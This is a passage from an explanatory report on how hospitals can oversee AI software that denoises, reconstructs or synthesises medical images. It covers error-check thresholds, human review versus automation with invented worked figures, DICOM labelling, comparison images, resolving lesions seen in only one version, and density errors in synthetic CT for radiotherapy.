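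A stricter threshold catches more errors but also flags more good images. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 scans, of which 100 contain an error that matters.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good scans flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 5% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches 30 more errors and adds 396 false alarms, or about 13 for each extra error caught. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches only 15 more errors and adds 1,485 false alarms, or 99 for each. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed error would do and what happens to a flagged scan. A rate of 99 false alarms per extra error may be acceptable if staff can check each flag by glancing at a conventional reconstruction, but even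 13 may be too many if every flag means calling the patient back.

The AQuA results show the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues chose a threshold that would miss as few errors as possible, so most of AQuA's mistakes should be false alarms. On the lung images it made about 53 mistakes, of which at most 12 could have been missed errors. In a hospital with few bad images, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flags than they did in this test.

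Checking many small patches also produces more false alarms. If software wrongly flags 1% of correct patches, a slice with 64 patches has a 47% chance of at least one false flag, and a scan with many slices will almost certainly have some. In the CT test, the first network flagged an average of more than two patches per slice on smooth images and more than four on sharp ones. A hospital that rejected every scan with a flagged patch would reject nearly all of them, so it needs a second rule, such as requiring flags at the same place on neighbouring slices, and has to test the two rules together.

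A threshold must also be tuned on enough known errors. If a check catches all 100 hallucinated images in a tuning set, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. The sFRC paper suggests that its settings can carry over to a different network if the body part, type of scan and degree of undersampling stay the same. Otherwise, the hospital or supplier would have to set the threshold again.

The tests of sFRC and AQuA used stored images and did not track patient outcomes. Before relying on either, a hospital could run it for a few months without acting on its flags. Staff would soon learn how many false alarms to expect. Missed errors are much harder to count because they are among the scans nobody has a reason to examine. With the middle threshold in the table, 20 errors remain among 9,425 unflagged scans. If the hospital obtained reference images for 300 of those scans at random, it would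 find fewer than one error on average.

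## Choosing between human review and full automation

An automatic check can pick out suspect images, but the hospital still has to decide who looks at them and what happens to the rest. The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What they can compare it with | What they can do | How much time they have | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image review | Every altered image | A conventional image, if the hospital provides one; otherwise earlier scans and their own knowledge | Accept or reject the image before use | Seconds or minutes per image, and less on busy days | The reviewer cannot see the error, or approves out of habit |
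| Review by exception | Only the flagged images | The same, but a few conventional images are easier to provide than thousands | Accept or reject a flagged image before use | More per image, because there are fewer | The check misses an error and nobody looks |
| System supervision | Samples, statistics and complaints | Reference images for the sample, and results from earlier months | Stop the software or change its settings | Days or weeks, but usually after use | Patients come to harm before a pattern emerges |
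| Full automation | Nothing about the alteration | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone reading the image becomes suspicious | None | Errors continue until something else reveals them |

How well human review works depends most on what reviewers can compare the altered image with. Reviewers who have only the altered image tend to accept plausible errors, even when they have fewer images to check. If an image is flagged, they know that something may be wrong but may still be unable to tell what.

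Even a good comparison does not guarantee the right outcome. MITRE, a US research organisation, reviewed failure-detection research and described a 1976 paper that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. In the Bern hip case, a radiologist without the conventional series would probably not have detected the error. One who had both series could still have failed to identify it, by deciding that the sharper images showed real damage. A radiologist who identifies an error cannot correct it if the scanner has deleted the measurements and the patient has gone home.

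### Gates, switches and levels of automation

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in the loop a "gate" and a person on the loop a "switch". With a gate, no image goes through until the person acts, whereas with a switch, images keep going through unless the person intervenes.

A hospital can tell whether human review is mandatory by checking what happens to an image when the reviewer is busy. If the image waits, review is mandatory. If the system releases it after ten minutes, review is optional, even if the screen has an "accept" button. Mandatory review could delay a stroke patient's scan at three in the morning, while optional review could let through an image that nobody has looked at. Review by exception holds only flagged images for approval and releases the rest without it.

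A mandatory signature counts as a gate in this scheme, even if people sign as a matter of routine. The label therefore describes only the reviewer's position in the process and does not show that the review works.

Baum and Laux also distinguish supervision by when it happens. A physicist who audits last month's images can protect only future patients. If the department holds each day's synthetic CTs until the physicist has checked a sample, the physicist can still stop the whole batch after finding a bad result. This is practical in radiotherapy when treatment does not start the same day. However, an isolated error outside the sample would get through.

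People can also control an automated system in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake. It acts too fast for the driver to correct, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A hospital does something similar when it sets the software to reject children's scans. Such limits are useful even with full automation, but they work only against problems that someone has foreseen.

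Some classifications describe the software's role instead of the reviewer's. The May 2026 version of the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to terminology for medical billing codes, divides software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Autonomous software has three levels. At level I, a clinician must decide whether to follow a recommendation. At level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At level III, the software acts and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

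These levels resemble the arrangements in the table, but they apply to software that interprets data or recommends treatment. A denoising program produces no interpretation or score, so the closest level is probably "assistive", which has the least independence. The program could have that label even if nobody ever reviews its alterations, so a hospital should not take the label as evidence of oversight.

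The arrangements can also be combined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using aggregate review to approve a system, monitoring it during use, and requiring individual approval for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes correcting single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people track performance over many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. For image-altering software, a radiologist might review scans before surgery while a physicist monitors the statistics for all scans.

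### The case for human review

Human reviewers can use information that is not in the scan. A radiologist may know that the patient has a lump where the altered image shows normal tissue, or that a surgeon removed part of the patient's liver. A network trained on ordinary livers might make the remaining part look too normal, and the radiologist could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about networks.

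Human review matters most for rare diseases and unusual patients. An automatic check tuned on common errors may miss the removal of a rare tumour, whereas a person can become suspicious without hundreds of examples and without anyone having predicted the error. A reviewer who sees the same odd defect in three hip images in one week can also alert the department before any formal audit.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that people can oversee narrow AI tools because they only have to judge whether the output makes sense in a wider context, not check how the tool works. Image-altering software is narrow, so this argument supports human review when an error would contradict the context. But a reviewer may miss an error that fits the context, such as a false lesion in a cancer patient.

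According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), human errors often come from fatigue, distraction or faulty perception, while AI errors often come from unfamiliar cases or missing context. Because these errors overlap only partly, people and AI can each compensate for some of the other's mistakes.

Accountability is another argument for having a person check the images. The same review reports that liability does not currently pass to an AI system as long as a clinician makes the final decision. A named reviewer can explain to a patient why the hospital used an image, and can refuse to use it. In a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, 45% said that radiologists should keep full responsibility for AI outputs that influence clinical decisions. But it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a false structure they had no way to detect,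 so this argument is good only if the reviewer has the means to judge the image.

### The case for full automation

Supporters of automation can point out that hospitals have used conventional reconstruction for decades without anyone approving each image before radiologists read it. If a neural network makes fewer errors than the method it replaces, it seems odd to require a review that the older method never needed. Granstedt and colleagues also stress that AI devices do not have to be perfect to be useful, especially when they improve on current care.

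A thorough review is impossible. A CT scan with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels contains almost 79 million pixels, and the software may have changed all of them. Radiologists already have little time for their existing work. The radiology review describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest radiographs in which reading each one without AI took 14.8 seconds on average. Spending another ten seconds checking the alteration would increase that time by about two-thirds. CT and MRI scans take longer to read, but they contain far more to check.

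A superficial review may leave patients less safe than no review, because a hospital that has a signature for every scan may see no need to keep conventional images or pay for audits. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which discusses AI coaching between therapy sessions, argues that as AI becomes more accurate, reviewers end up passively watching for rare errors, "exactly the kind of task humans perform worst". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise predicts that case-by-case approval will turn into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the ability.

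Human reviewers can also do harm by rejecting a good image, which could mean another scan or a delay in treatment. Unlike software, they can get tired by the end of a shift.

Breast screening provides some evidence that people do not have to review everything. The radiology review describes a simulation based on more than 280,000 mammography examinations, in which AI served as the second reader when it agreed with the first human reader, and a second human read only the cases where they disagreed. This could maintain screening performance while removing up to 87% of the second human readings. The result supports review by exception more than full automation, because a person still read every mammogram. The human and the AI also both worked from unaltered images. If software had already erased a cancer from the image, both could miss it and agree on the wrong result.

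### Is conventional reconstruction a good precedent?

Hospitals could leave conventional reconstruction unreviewed largely because its errors are usually recognisable. Granstedt and colleagues write that conventional methods behave predictably, so clinicians can recognise the errors and adapt. For example, a radiologist who thinks a smoothing option has blurred a lesion can turn it off. But when an AI method hallucinates, the radiologist may see no reason to turn it off.

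Software with fewer errors can therefore cause more harm if its errors are harder to recognise. In an invented example, a conventional method makes 50 harmful errors in 10,000 scans and readers recognise 90% of them, leaving 5 unnoticed. A neural network makes only 20, but readers recognise 10% of them, leaving 18 unnoticed. Granstedt and colleagues warn, without giving numbers, that an AI model may lead to worse outcomes even if it produces fewer harmful errors.

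Conventional images can also hide disease, as the low-dose ones did in the Norwegian liver study, although readers could at least tell from the graininess that those scans were poor. A hospital can test both kinds of software for what matters, which is whether readers can recognise a particular error or at least tell that the image is unreliable.

Automation in radiology also differs from automation in a cockpit. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, defines automation as a machine independently doing something that a human used to do. But nobody ever calculated CT images by hand in routine practice. A pilot can take over from an autopilot, while a radiologist whose reconstruction network fails can only turn to another program or another scan. Human control of image-altering software therefore depends heavily on having a fallback image.

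The history of conventional reconstruction does not justify fully automating methods that produce plausible errors. It suggests that full automation could be justified by good evidence that readers recognise the errors or that the errors rarely affect the clinical task. The other two arguments for automation are reasons to improve the review. A reviewer with a comparison image can concentrate on the parts that affect the diagnosis instead of inspecting 79 million pixels. If a review is only a formality, removing it ends the false assurance but does not correct the errors.

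### A worked example

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected value of each. The method requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for each, the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and how often failures occur. A hospital can apply the same idea when deciding whether a person should review altered images.

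Every input in this example is invented. A hospital makes 10,000 scans, and the software harmfully alters 100 of them. A reader who sees only the altered image catches 10% of the harmful alterations, while a reader who also has a comparison image catches 70%. Both readers wrongly reject 5% of the good images they review. An automatic check flags 500 scans, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The example assumes for now that the fallback image is always sound, so replacing a bad image removes the harm.

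| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Scans that a person reviews | Harmful alterations left | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation without a check | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Per-image review, altered image only | 10,000 | 90 | 495 |
| Per-image review with a comparison image | 10,000 | 30 | 495 |
| Review by exception with a comparison image | 500 | 44 | 21 |
| Automatic replacement of every flagged image | 0 | 20 | 420 |

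In review by exception, the reader catches 56 (70%) of the 80 harmful images that the check flagged. The reader releases the other 24 and the check missed 20 more, so 44 harmful images remain. Automatic replacement leaves only the 20 that the check missed. It is a form of full automation because nobody reviews the alteration.

Adding a person more than doubles the number of harmful images that get through. A reviewer who sees only flagged images cannot find the 20 harmful ones that the check missed, and adds to them by releasing some flagged images that are harmful. The main benefit of review in this arrangement is that the person also releases 399 of the 420 good images that automatic replacement would have discarded.

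The reviewer saves 399 good images and lets through 24 bad ones, or about 17 good images for each bad one. Review is therefore worthwhile if 17 unnecessary replacements do more harm than one bad image, which depends on the fallback. If the fallback is a slightly grainier reconstruction that supports the same diagnosis, 17 replacements probably do no more harm than one bad image, and the hospital should replace every flagged image automatically. If the fallback is a second CT scan, automatic replacement would give 420 patients an unnecessary dose of radiation, which makes review much more attractive.

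Reviewing every scan with a comparison image leaves 30 harmful alterations, compared with 44 for review by exception. But it requires twenty times as many reviews and rejects 495 good images instead of 21. At two minutes per scan, another invented figure, reviewing every scan would take 333 hours, while review by exception would take about 17.

The example probably overstates the benefit of reviewing every scan, because it assumes that readers are equally attentive in both cases. Only 1 in 100 scans contains a harmful alteration when readers see them all, compared with 16 in 100 among the flagged scans. If the monotony of seeing so few harmful alterations reduces the catch rate from 70% to below 56%, reviewing every scan leaves more harmful images undetected than reviewing only the flagged ones. The example may also overstate the benefit of reviewing only flagged scans, because it assumes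 that the errors the check finds are no harder for a person to confirm than other errors. A hospital would have to test that assumption.

Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for cases where people and AI together perform better than either alone. The check and the reviewer together leave more harmful images than the check with automatic replacement, but they keep far more good ones. Whether the combination is better overall depends on how the hospital weighs leaving harmful images against losing good ones.

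### When the fallback image is poor

The ranking changes if the fallback can also cause harm. For example, a fast MRI scan may collect too few measurements for a useful conventional reconstruction, so falling back to one could hide a lesion that the network's image showed correctly.

Suppose that 10% of fallback images are harmful, another invented figure. Replacing all 500 flagged images removes 80 harmful alterations but introduces 50 harmful fallback images, so the total rises from 20 to 70. In review by exception, the reader replaces only 77 images, 56 bad and 21 good. This introduces about 8 harmful images and brings the total to about 52, the lowest of the five arrangements.

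Reviewing every scan with a comparison image replaces 565 images and leaves about 87 harmful ones. Reviewing the altered image alone gives the worst result, about 141 harmful images, because the reader catches only 10 bad images and replaces 495 good ones. Without any oversight, the hospital would have 100 harmful images. With these inputs, review by exception leaves fewer harmful images than automatic replacement once about 6% of the fallback images are harmful.

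This calculation assumes that reviewers still catch 70% of the errors, which may be unrealistic. The comparison image and the fallback are often the same conventional reconstruction, and if it is too noisy to replace the altered image, it may also be too noisy to reveal the errors. If 10% of the fallback images are harmful and reviewers catch fewer than about 45% of the flagged errors, automatic replacement is better again. However, the calculation ignores that a reviewer who sees that the fallback is useless can ask for another scan.

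A hospital with a poor fallback therefore cannot solve its problem just by adding reviewers. Taking more measurements may help more, because it improves the altered image, the comparison and the fallback.

### A decision procedure

The hospital should decide separately for each clinical use of the software, because the same denoising program may be harmless in one examination and dangerous in another. Each step below can rule out some of the arrangements.

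1. Judge the severity. The doctors who use the images write down what could happen to a patient if the software added a structure or removed one. A false liver lesion might lead to a biopsy, and a missing one might lead a surgeon to leave a tumour behind. If neither would change the patient's care, system supervision is probably enough.
2. Ask whether anything would reveal the error before it does lasting harm. A biopsy or another type of scan may expose a false lesion before treatment begins. A missing lesion may show up on the next scan, but the delay can matter. Nobody can take back a dose of radiation or an operation. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves human-on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems, and a serious error that nothing would reveal in time is a high risk by any standard.
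3. Find out whether reviewers will have a comparison image before the altered image is used. Without one, per-image review will catch little beyond gross failures. If the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the hospital should then obtain a comparison or use a conventional scan instead. Adding a signature does not make the altered image safer.
4. Measure the reviewers. Using paired images from the acceptance test, the hospital counts how many harmful alterations they catch and how many good images they reject. It does the same for the automatic check, examines the quality of the fallback images, and repeats the calculation above with its own numbers. The doctors decide how many unnecessary replacements they would accept to avoid one harmful image.
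5. Calculate the workload. The hospital multiplies the number of reviews by the time each one took in the test, including the time to find and open the comparison. If staff cannot do that many, it can restrict the software to fewer uses, review only flagged images, or replace them automatically if the fallback is good. Asking reviewers to work faster would invalidate the catch rate measured in step 4.

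These steps may lead to different treatment for different flagged images. A hospital could automatically replace those with the worst scores and send borderline ones to a specialist. For automated triage, the radiology review similarly recommends leaving all borderline or ambiguous examinations to experts.

Borderline cases are also the hardest, so the remaining human work may become more demanding as the volume falls. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Frequent false alarms are also tiring. The radiology review cites a survey of 6,726 radiologists in China in which those who used AI more often to interpret images reported more burnout. The review attributes this partly to the effort of dismissing false positives. The survey cannot prove that AI caused the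 burnout, but a hospital should include false alarms when it estimates the workload.

Whichever arrangement the hospital chooses, some supervision of the whole system is sensible, because reviewers can become less attentive and a check can stop working after an update, and neither problem is visible in a single image. The hospital also needs the authority to act on what it finds. The law may require a stricter arrangement than the one the procedure leads to.

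For the half-dose liver CT in the earlier acceptance test, the right choice under the procedure depends on the purpose of the scan. Before surgery, a missed metastasis could cause severe and irreversible harm. The hospital could compare the altered image with a conventional reconstruction, but both come from the same half-dose measurements and may lack the same small lesions. The hospital should use the standard dose because no reviewer can recover lesions missing from both images. System supervision may be enough for follow-up of known metastases over 10 mm, because readers still found these lesions in the test and another scan is due in a few months.

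The decision is easier for the accelerated hip scan from Bern. A surgeon might operate on the apparent cartilage damage, which could cause lasting harm, and the conventional series that exposed the error took only about a minute longer. The department should keep the conventional series, at least for patients who may need surgery.

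## Giving reviewers something to compare with

Keeping the conventional hip series protects a patient only if the radiologist knows that software altered the other series, can open both quickly, and has permission to act on a difference. The altered image should carry a visible notice with the software's version and strength setting, because the hospital approved only the versions and settings it tested. The reviewer also needs a less processed image made from the same measurements, a way to switch between the two within about a second, and the authority to reject the altered image or order a repeat scan without asking a manager first.

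### A full scan or a shortened one

If a hospital scans at its usual dose and uses a network only to remove the remaining grain, the conventional image is the one its radiologists would have read before the hospital bought the software. Keeping that image gives the reviewer a real comparison and a sound fallback.

If the hospital has cut the dose or shortened the scan because the software will compensate, no full-quality image of the patient exists. A conventional reconstruction may be so grainy or distorted that the absence of a lesion from it means little, but it still shows the reviewer how little the scanner measured. In the FDA researchers' brain example, a radiologist with both eightfold images would at least have known to be careful. But the lesion was missing from both, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

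The problem grows with acceleration. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) cites a study of one network's T2-weighted images, which found 100% suitable for general diagnostic use at fourfold acceleration, 97% at sixfold, 62% at eightfold and 3% at twelvefold. At the higher accelerations, a proper comparison requires more measurements, such as one conventional series through the region that treatment depends on.

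Software that produces a new type of scan gives the reviewer a weaker basis for comparison. *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) describes a network that uses a breast MRI taken before an injection of contrast agent to predict how the scan would look afterwards. A radiologist can check the earlier scan to see whether the software has distorted the anatomy. However, that scan does not show how the tissue would have taken up the agent, which is the reason for giving the injection. In difficult cases, where the tumour's margins were unclear before the injection, the network did not reliably reproduce its exact boundaries.

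### What the image file records

Hospitals store and exchange medical images in a standard format called DICOM. Each file contains the pixels and a set of labelled fields that describe the patient, the scanner and the image. Several fields can record processing, but none reliably identifies an altered image.

The most prominent is Image Type. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026) distinguishes an "original" image, based on original or source data, from a "derived" one, which software has calculated from the pixels of other images. For some CT and MRI formats, DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2024) specifies that an image reconstructed directly from k-space or X-ray measurements is original. A network that cleans up a finished image should produce a derived one, while a network that works on the raw measurements may produce an original. A radiologist could easily take "original"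 to mean that no AI was involved.

| Field | What it can record | Why it may not reveal the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Image Type | Original or derived | A deep learning reconstruction may count as original |
| Derivation Description and Derivation Code Sequence | How software made a derived image, in words or codes | Both are optional, and the standard codes include smoothing and edge enhancement but not AI denoising or super-resolution |
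| Source Image Sequence | The images that the software started from | It is optional, and a network that starts from raw measurements has no source image to list |
| Reconstruction Algorithm, in some CT formats | Filtered back projection or iterative reconstruction | The standard has no term for deep learning |
| Convolution Kernel, in CT | A label for the reconstruction filter or algorithm | It is optional in ordinary CT files, and the wording varies between suppliers |
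| Synthetic Data | Whether any of the content is artificial | It is optional, and may not cover deep learning reconstruction |

The derivation codes come from DICOM's *Content Mapping Resource* (2026), which allows suppliers to add their own codes. The optional derivation fields are in the 2024 edition of DICOM, and the reconstruction terms are in the 2026 edition.

The Synthetic Data field seems the obvious place for a warning. DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) introduced it mainly for artificial images used in training and testing, as distinct from images reconstructed from a scanner's data. A supplier could reasonably answer "no" for a deep learning reconstruction because it starts from real measurements. But "no" means that all the content is "a faithful representation of acquired data", and an invented loop of bowel is not. The answer should be easier for a generated contrast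 image or a synthetic CT. Any content that software derives from a synthetic file should carry the same flag, so that the warning stays with a synthetic CT through later processing. IHE's *AI White Paper Updates*, a proposal from a group that promotes the consistent use of health data standards, already lists synthetic contrast and the generation of thin slices as clinical uses.

DICOM recently added a better way to record one kind of alteration, the use of software to reduce the streaks that metal implants cause on CT. DICOM's *Add metal artifact reduction metadata in CT* (2026), the January proposal for the change, noted that the standard had no explicit way to show that this had been done. The current CT fields record whether the streaks were reduced and give details of the algorithm, which must include its name and version and can include its settings. The proposal also had a code for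 AI-based methods. The whole record is optional, so if it is missing, software may or may not have reduced the streaks. A hospital buying a denoising program could ask the supplier to record the same details in the Derivation Description.

A hospital can find out what its own scanner records by processing one phantom scan with the AI off and then at each strength, and comparing the fields in the resulting files. The supplier's conformance statement, which describes how a product uses DICOM, should explain any private labels.

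A complete record doesn't help radiologists if they never see it. IHE's *AI Results* sets minimum display requirements for results such as findings, and Visage Imaging's *AI Results* describes a viewer that can show the name and version of the algorithm behind a result. Both documents cover what AI adds to an image, so a viewer that meets the requirements may still not show that AI has altered the image itself. The hospital should send test files through its own viewer and check what appears on the screen. A simple workaround is to put the information in the series name, for example "Liver, AI denoised, high, v3.2".

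### Keeping the less processed image

The scanner's raw measurements are the best thing to archive, because the hospital can use them to reconstruct the image with any method. But they take up a lot of storage, and scanners often delete them. The hospital should keep them at least until the radiologist has signed the report, and longer if someone has questioned the image.

A conventional series is much easier to keep. A CT scan with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, takes up about 157 megabytes before compression, so 10,000 scans need about 1.6 terabytes. The hospital should set the scanner to produce this series automatically, because staff who have to request it will do so mainly when something already looks wrong. It should keep the series for as long as the altered one, because another doctor may rely on a false detail in the altered one years later.

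The DICOM standard requires a derived image to have its own identifier if the change is likely to affect how a professional interprets it, so an archive can hold the original and the altered version without confusing them. DICOM has also added a way to store CT images meant for further processing separately from those meant for reading. This could keep extra series off the radiologist's list, but a comparison image needs to be on it.

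### Showing the two versions

The viewer should show both versions at the same slice, magnification and brightness setting, so that the only differences between them are the software's changes. A radiologist who reads the altered image and switches only at suspicious spots can catch false additions, but won't check the places where the software has removed a lesion. To find removals, the radiologist also has to look through the conventional image, at least in the organs that matter for the clinical question.

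For CT, thicker conventional slices make this quicker. Averaging five neighbouring 1 mm slices reduces random noise by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5) without a neural network, and leaves 60 images to view instead of 300. But averaging also fades lesions thinner than the new slice.

A difference map shows the result of subtracting one version from the other. If a denoising program has removed only noise, the map should look like random speckle, and a recognisable blob or vessel in it deserves attention. The map works less well for super-resolution, because sharpening changes every edge. For a heavily shortened MRI scan, artefacts in the conventional image may fill the map and hide important changes.

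An uncertainty map shows where the software estimates that its own errors could be large, and it needs no second image. Heckel and colleagues doubt that radiologists would review both a reconstruction and its map, and they consider it unclear how best to use such maps.

Experiments with readers have not settled whether uncertainty maps help reviewers. In the breast MRI study, four radiologists assessed 40 cases with synthetic contrast, and the maps gave them guidance they could act on in 49% of evaluations. The study reports the radiologists' confidence, but not whether they made fewer mistakes or how long they took. *Uncertainty-Aware and Lesion-Specific Image Synthesis in Multiple Sclerosis Magnetic Resonance Imaging* proposes the maps as an aid to reading synthetic brain scans. Its two readers counted more lesions on the synthetic images than on one of the real scans used to make them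 (averages of 26.7 against 22.5 for one reader, and 22.8 against 19.9 for the other). These counts compare types of image, so they do not show what the maps contributed.

Studies of AI that outlines organs or disease have measured how uncertainty information affects review time. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of AI outlines. With uncertainty information, average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds, and trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), four radiation oncologists also worked faster with uncertainty maps, and tended not to edit outlines where uncertainty was low. This saves time if the map is right, but the map directs attention away from errors the network makes with low uncertainty.

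Heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced an AI classification, have had similar results. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not significantly improve the accuracy of four radiologists, although three of them valued it for checking the algorithm.

None of these experiments measured whether readers caught more false or missing structures in altered images. Even basic tests with readers are uncommon. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both an image-quality score and a reader assessment on the same data. The true number may be higher, because the studies were classified from titles, abstracts and index terms.

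The case for showing a conventional image is stronger than the case for maps, though indirect. Wang's readers recognised many of the synthetic X-rays they had missed once they saw a real one alongside, and comparison exposed the false cartilage damage in Bern. A hospital should therefore provide the conventional image first and treat maps as an experiment. It can test them when it measures its reviewers on the acceptance-test pairs. One group would see only the altered image, a second could switch between the altered and conventional images, and a third could do the same and would also have a map.

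### Who checks what, and when

ACR and SIIM exclude AI reconstruction from their practice parameter, but their division of roles is still a useful starting point. They want technologists who work with AI to know how to judge the quality of its input and correct problems. Medical physicists help validate tools on site and decide when to go back to an earlier arrangement. Physicians who use an AI tool should be able to do the same work without it and judge whether its output is valid.

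The technologist is usually the only one of the three who sees the images while the patient is still there. The technologist should check the conventional image first, because the altered one may hide the effects of movement or a weak signal. The technologist only needs to confirm, without making a diagnosis, that the scan covers the right area, that the patient kept still and belongs to the group for which the hospital approved the software, and that the noise is below an agreed limit.

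If the scan fails, the hospital's rules should state what the technologist can do alone. Repeating a short MRI series takes a few minutes. A repeat CT adds radiation, and the contrast agent may already have left the area being imaged, so the technologist should call the radiologist first. For examinations in which an error could lead straight to surgery, a radiologist should compare the two versions before the patient leaves.

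The medical physicist sets the noise limit, confirms that both series come from the same measurements, and rechecks the labels and display after every update. When a radiologist questions an image, the physicist can reprocess it and look for a cause in the scanner's settings. DICOM's *Record CT Image Quality Reference Parameters* (2026), a proposal from March, would make this easier by recording the scanner's target noise level.

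The radiologist decides whether to use the altered image and, if they reject it, records why. ACR and SIIM recommend logging acceptances, rejections and overrides in a standard form. Tick boxes for a few common reasons will probably produce more reports than a blank page, especially at night.

### When a lesion appears in only one version

Suppose a woman with a history of bowel cancer has a liver CT at the usual dose. The denoised image shows a dark spot 8 mm across, but the radiologist sees nothing there on the conventional image.

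The conventional image can be wrong. In the phantom study by Bellmann and colleagues, deep learning still scored highest when readers also had to mark the correct place, with 0.407 against 0.338 for iterative reconstruction and 0.313 for filtered back projection. Kanan's team also found real metastases that readers had missed on conventional images. The software may have revealed a real metastasis or created a false one from noise, and the radiologist can narrow down which in six steps.

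1. Rule out a mismatch. The radiologist checks that both images come from the same scan and show the same level, with the same slice thickness and brightness settings. A thick slice can dilute a small lesion until it disappears.
2. Measure the spot on the conventional image. Suppose that noise makes the average brightness of an 8 mm sphere of healthy liver vary with a standard deviation of 3 HU. A spot 9 HU darker than its surroundings is then three standard deviations away, which sounds convincing. But a liver of 1,500 cm³ has the volume of about 5,600 such spheres, and noise alone would produce about eight dips that deep. The network may have turned one of them into a lesion. A spot 15 HU darker is very unlikely to be noise, though it could still be something harmless. If there is no difference at all, the network probably supplied the spot.
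3. Reprocess the measurements. The physicist tries a lower strength and a different conventional method. A spot that appears only at the highest strength is more suspicious. If it shows up in another conventional image, the network did not invent it, but it may still be noise, because every version shares the same measurements.
4. Look for independent evidence, such as an earlier scan or images from another moment after the contrast injection. A colleague's opinion of the same two images is weaker evidence. According to Mai and colleagues, readers in a 2020 comparison of MRI reconstructions agreed poorly, scoring 0.457 and 0.386 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.
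5. Decide whether to scan again. If the question remains open and the answer would change treatment, the patient needs a different test, such as a liver MRI. A surgeon should not remove tissue because of a spot that only the altered image shows.
6. Report the disagreement. The radiologist might write, "8 mm lesion seen only on the AI-denoised series, not confirmed on the conventional series. MRI recommended." The hospital keeps both versions and the raw measurements, and tells the physicist.

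The same steps apply if the spot appears only on the conventional image. It may be noise that the software correctly removed, or a metastasis that it erased. The radiologist should not dismiss it just because the other image looks cleaner.

With a shortened scan, steps 2 and 3 may achieve little, and the best response is to acquire a new series with full measurements. This took about three minutes for the hip in Bern, which is a small delay if someone notices the problem while the patient is still in the scanner.

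## Altered images that no radiologist reads

In radiotherapy, an altered image may go straight into a calculation without a radiologist looking at it, so no radiologist can question a suspicious lesion. Planning software uses a synthetic CT, which is generated by software from an MRI scan, to work out how much each part of the body weakens the treatment beam. Doctors generally outline the tumour on the MRI scan, so they may never study the synthetic CT.

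Granstedt and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers this case, because the user who finds an error plausible can be an algorithm. A dose program does very little to check whether an image is plausible. It will calculate a dose even if the image shows a skull made partly of air, and the resulting dose map can look normal.

### Estimating density from an MRI scan

A CT scanner measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, and planning software uses a calibration table to convert those values into electron density. MRI records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat, and the strength of those signals does not directly depend on electron density. Hard bone and air cause the most trouble because both give little signal and look dark, even though bone is the densest normal tissue and air has almost no density.

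A network trained on patients who had both an MRI and a CT learns which CT value usually goes with a given MRI brightness in given surroundings. This is how a dark band around the brain becomes skull and a dark pocket behind the nose becomes air. *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR-only brain radiotherapy* (Lee, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens program that does this from a single type of MRI. The program includes a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell real CTs from synthetic ones and so trains the first to produce realistic results.

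A realistic image can still show the patient's anatomy incorrectly. *Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography* (Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello, 2025) excludes patients whose skull is still open after surgery, because the software draws it closed.

### How a density error changes the dose

Along a single beam, a simple approximation of the dose is

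D = D₀ × e^(−μL)

where D₀ is the dose with no tissue in the way, and L is the thickness of the tissue in centimetres multiplied by its density relative to water. For a typical treatment beam, μ is about 0.04 per centimetre. The formula ignores scattered radiation, which matters most beside air and metal.

If the beam crosses 1 cm of skull with a relative density of 1.6 but the synthetic CT shows soft tissue there, L is 0.6 cm too short and the calculated dose is about 2.4% too high. The tumour then receives less than the doctor prescribed. If the synthetic CT instead shows bone filling a 2 cm sinus, L is 3.2 cm too long and the calculated dose is 12% too low. The planning software will compensate by strengthening the beam, and the tissue behind the sinus will receive too much.

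Most treatments aim beams from many directions, which reduces the effect of such errors on the total dose. If a fifth of the dose passes through the sinus, the total would be off by about 2.4%, still above the 2% that Nella and colleagues take as the limit for clinical use.

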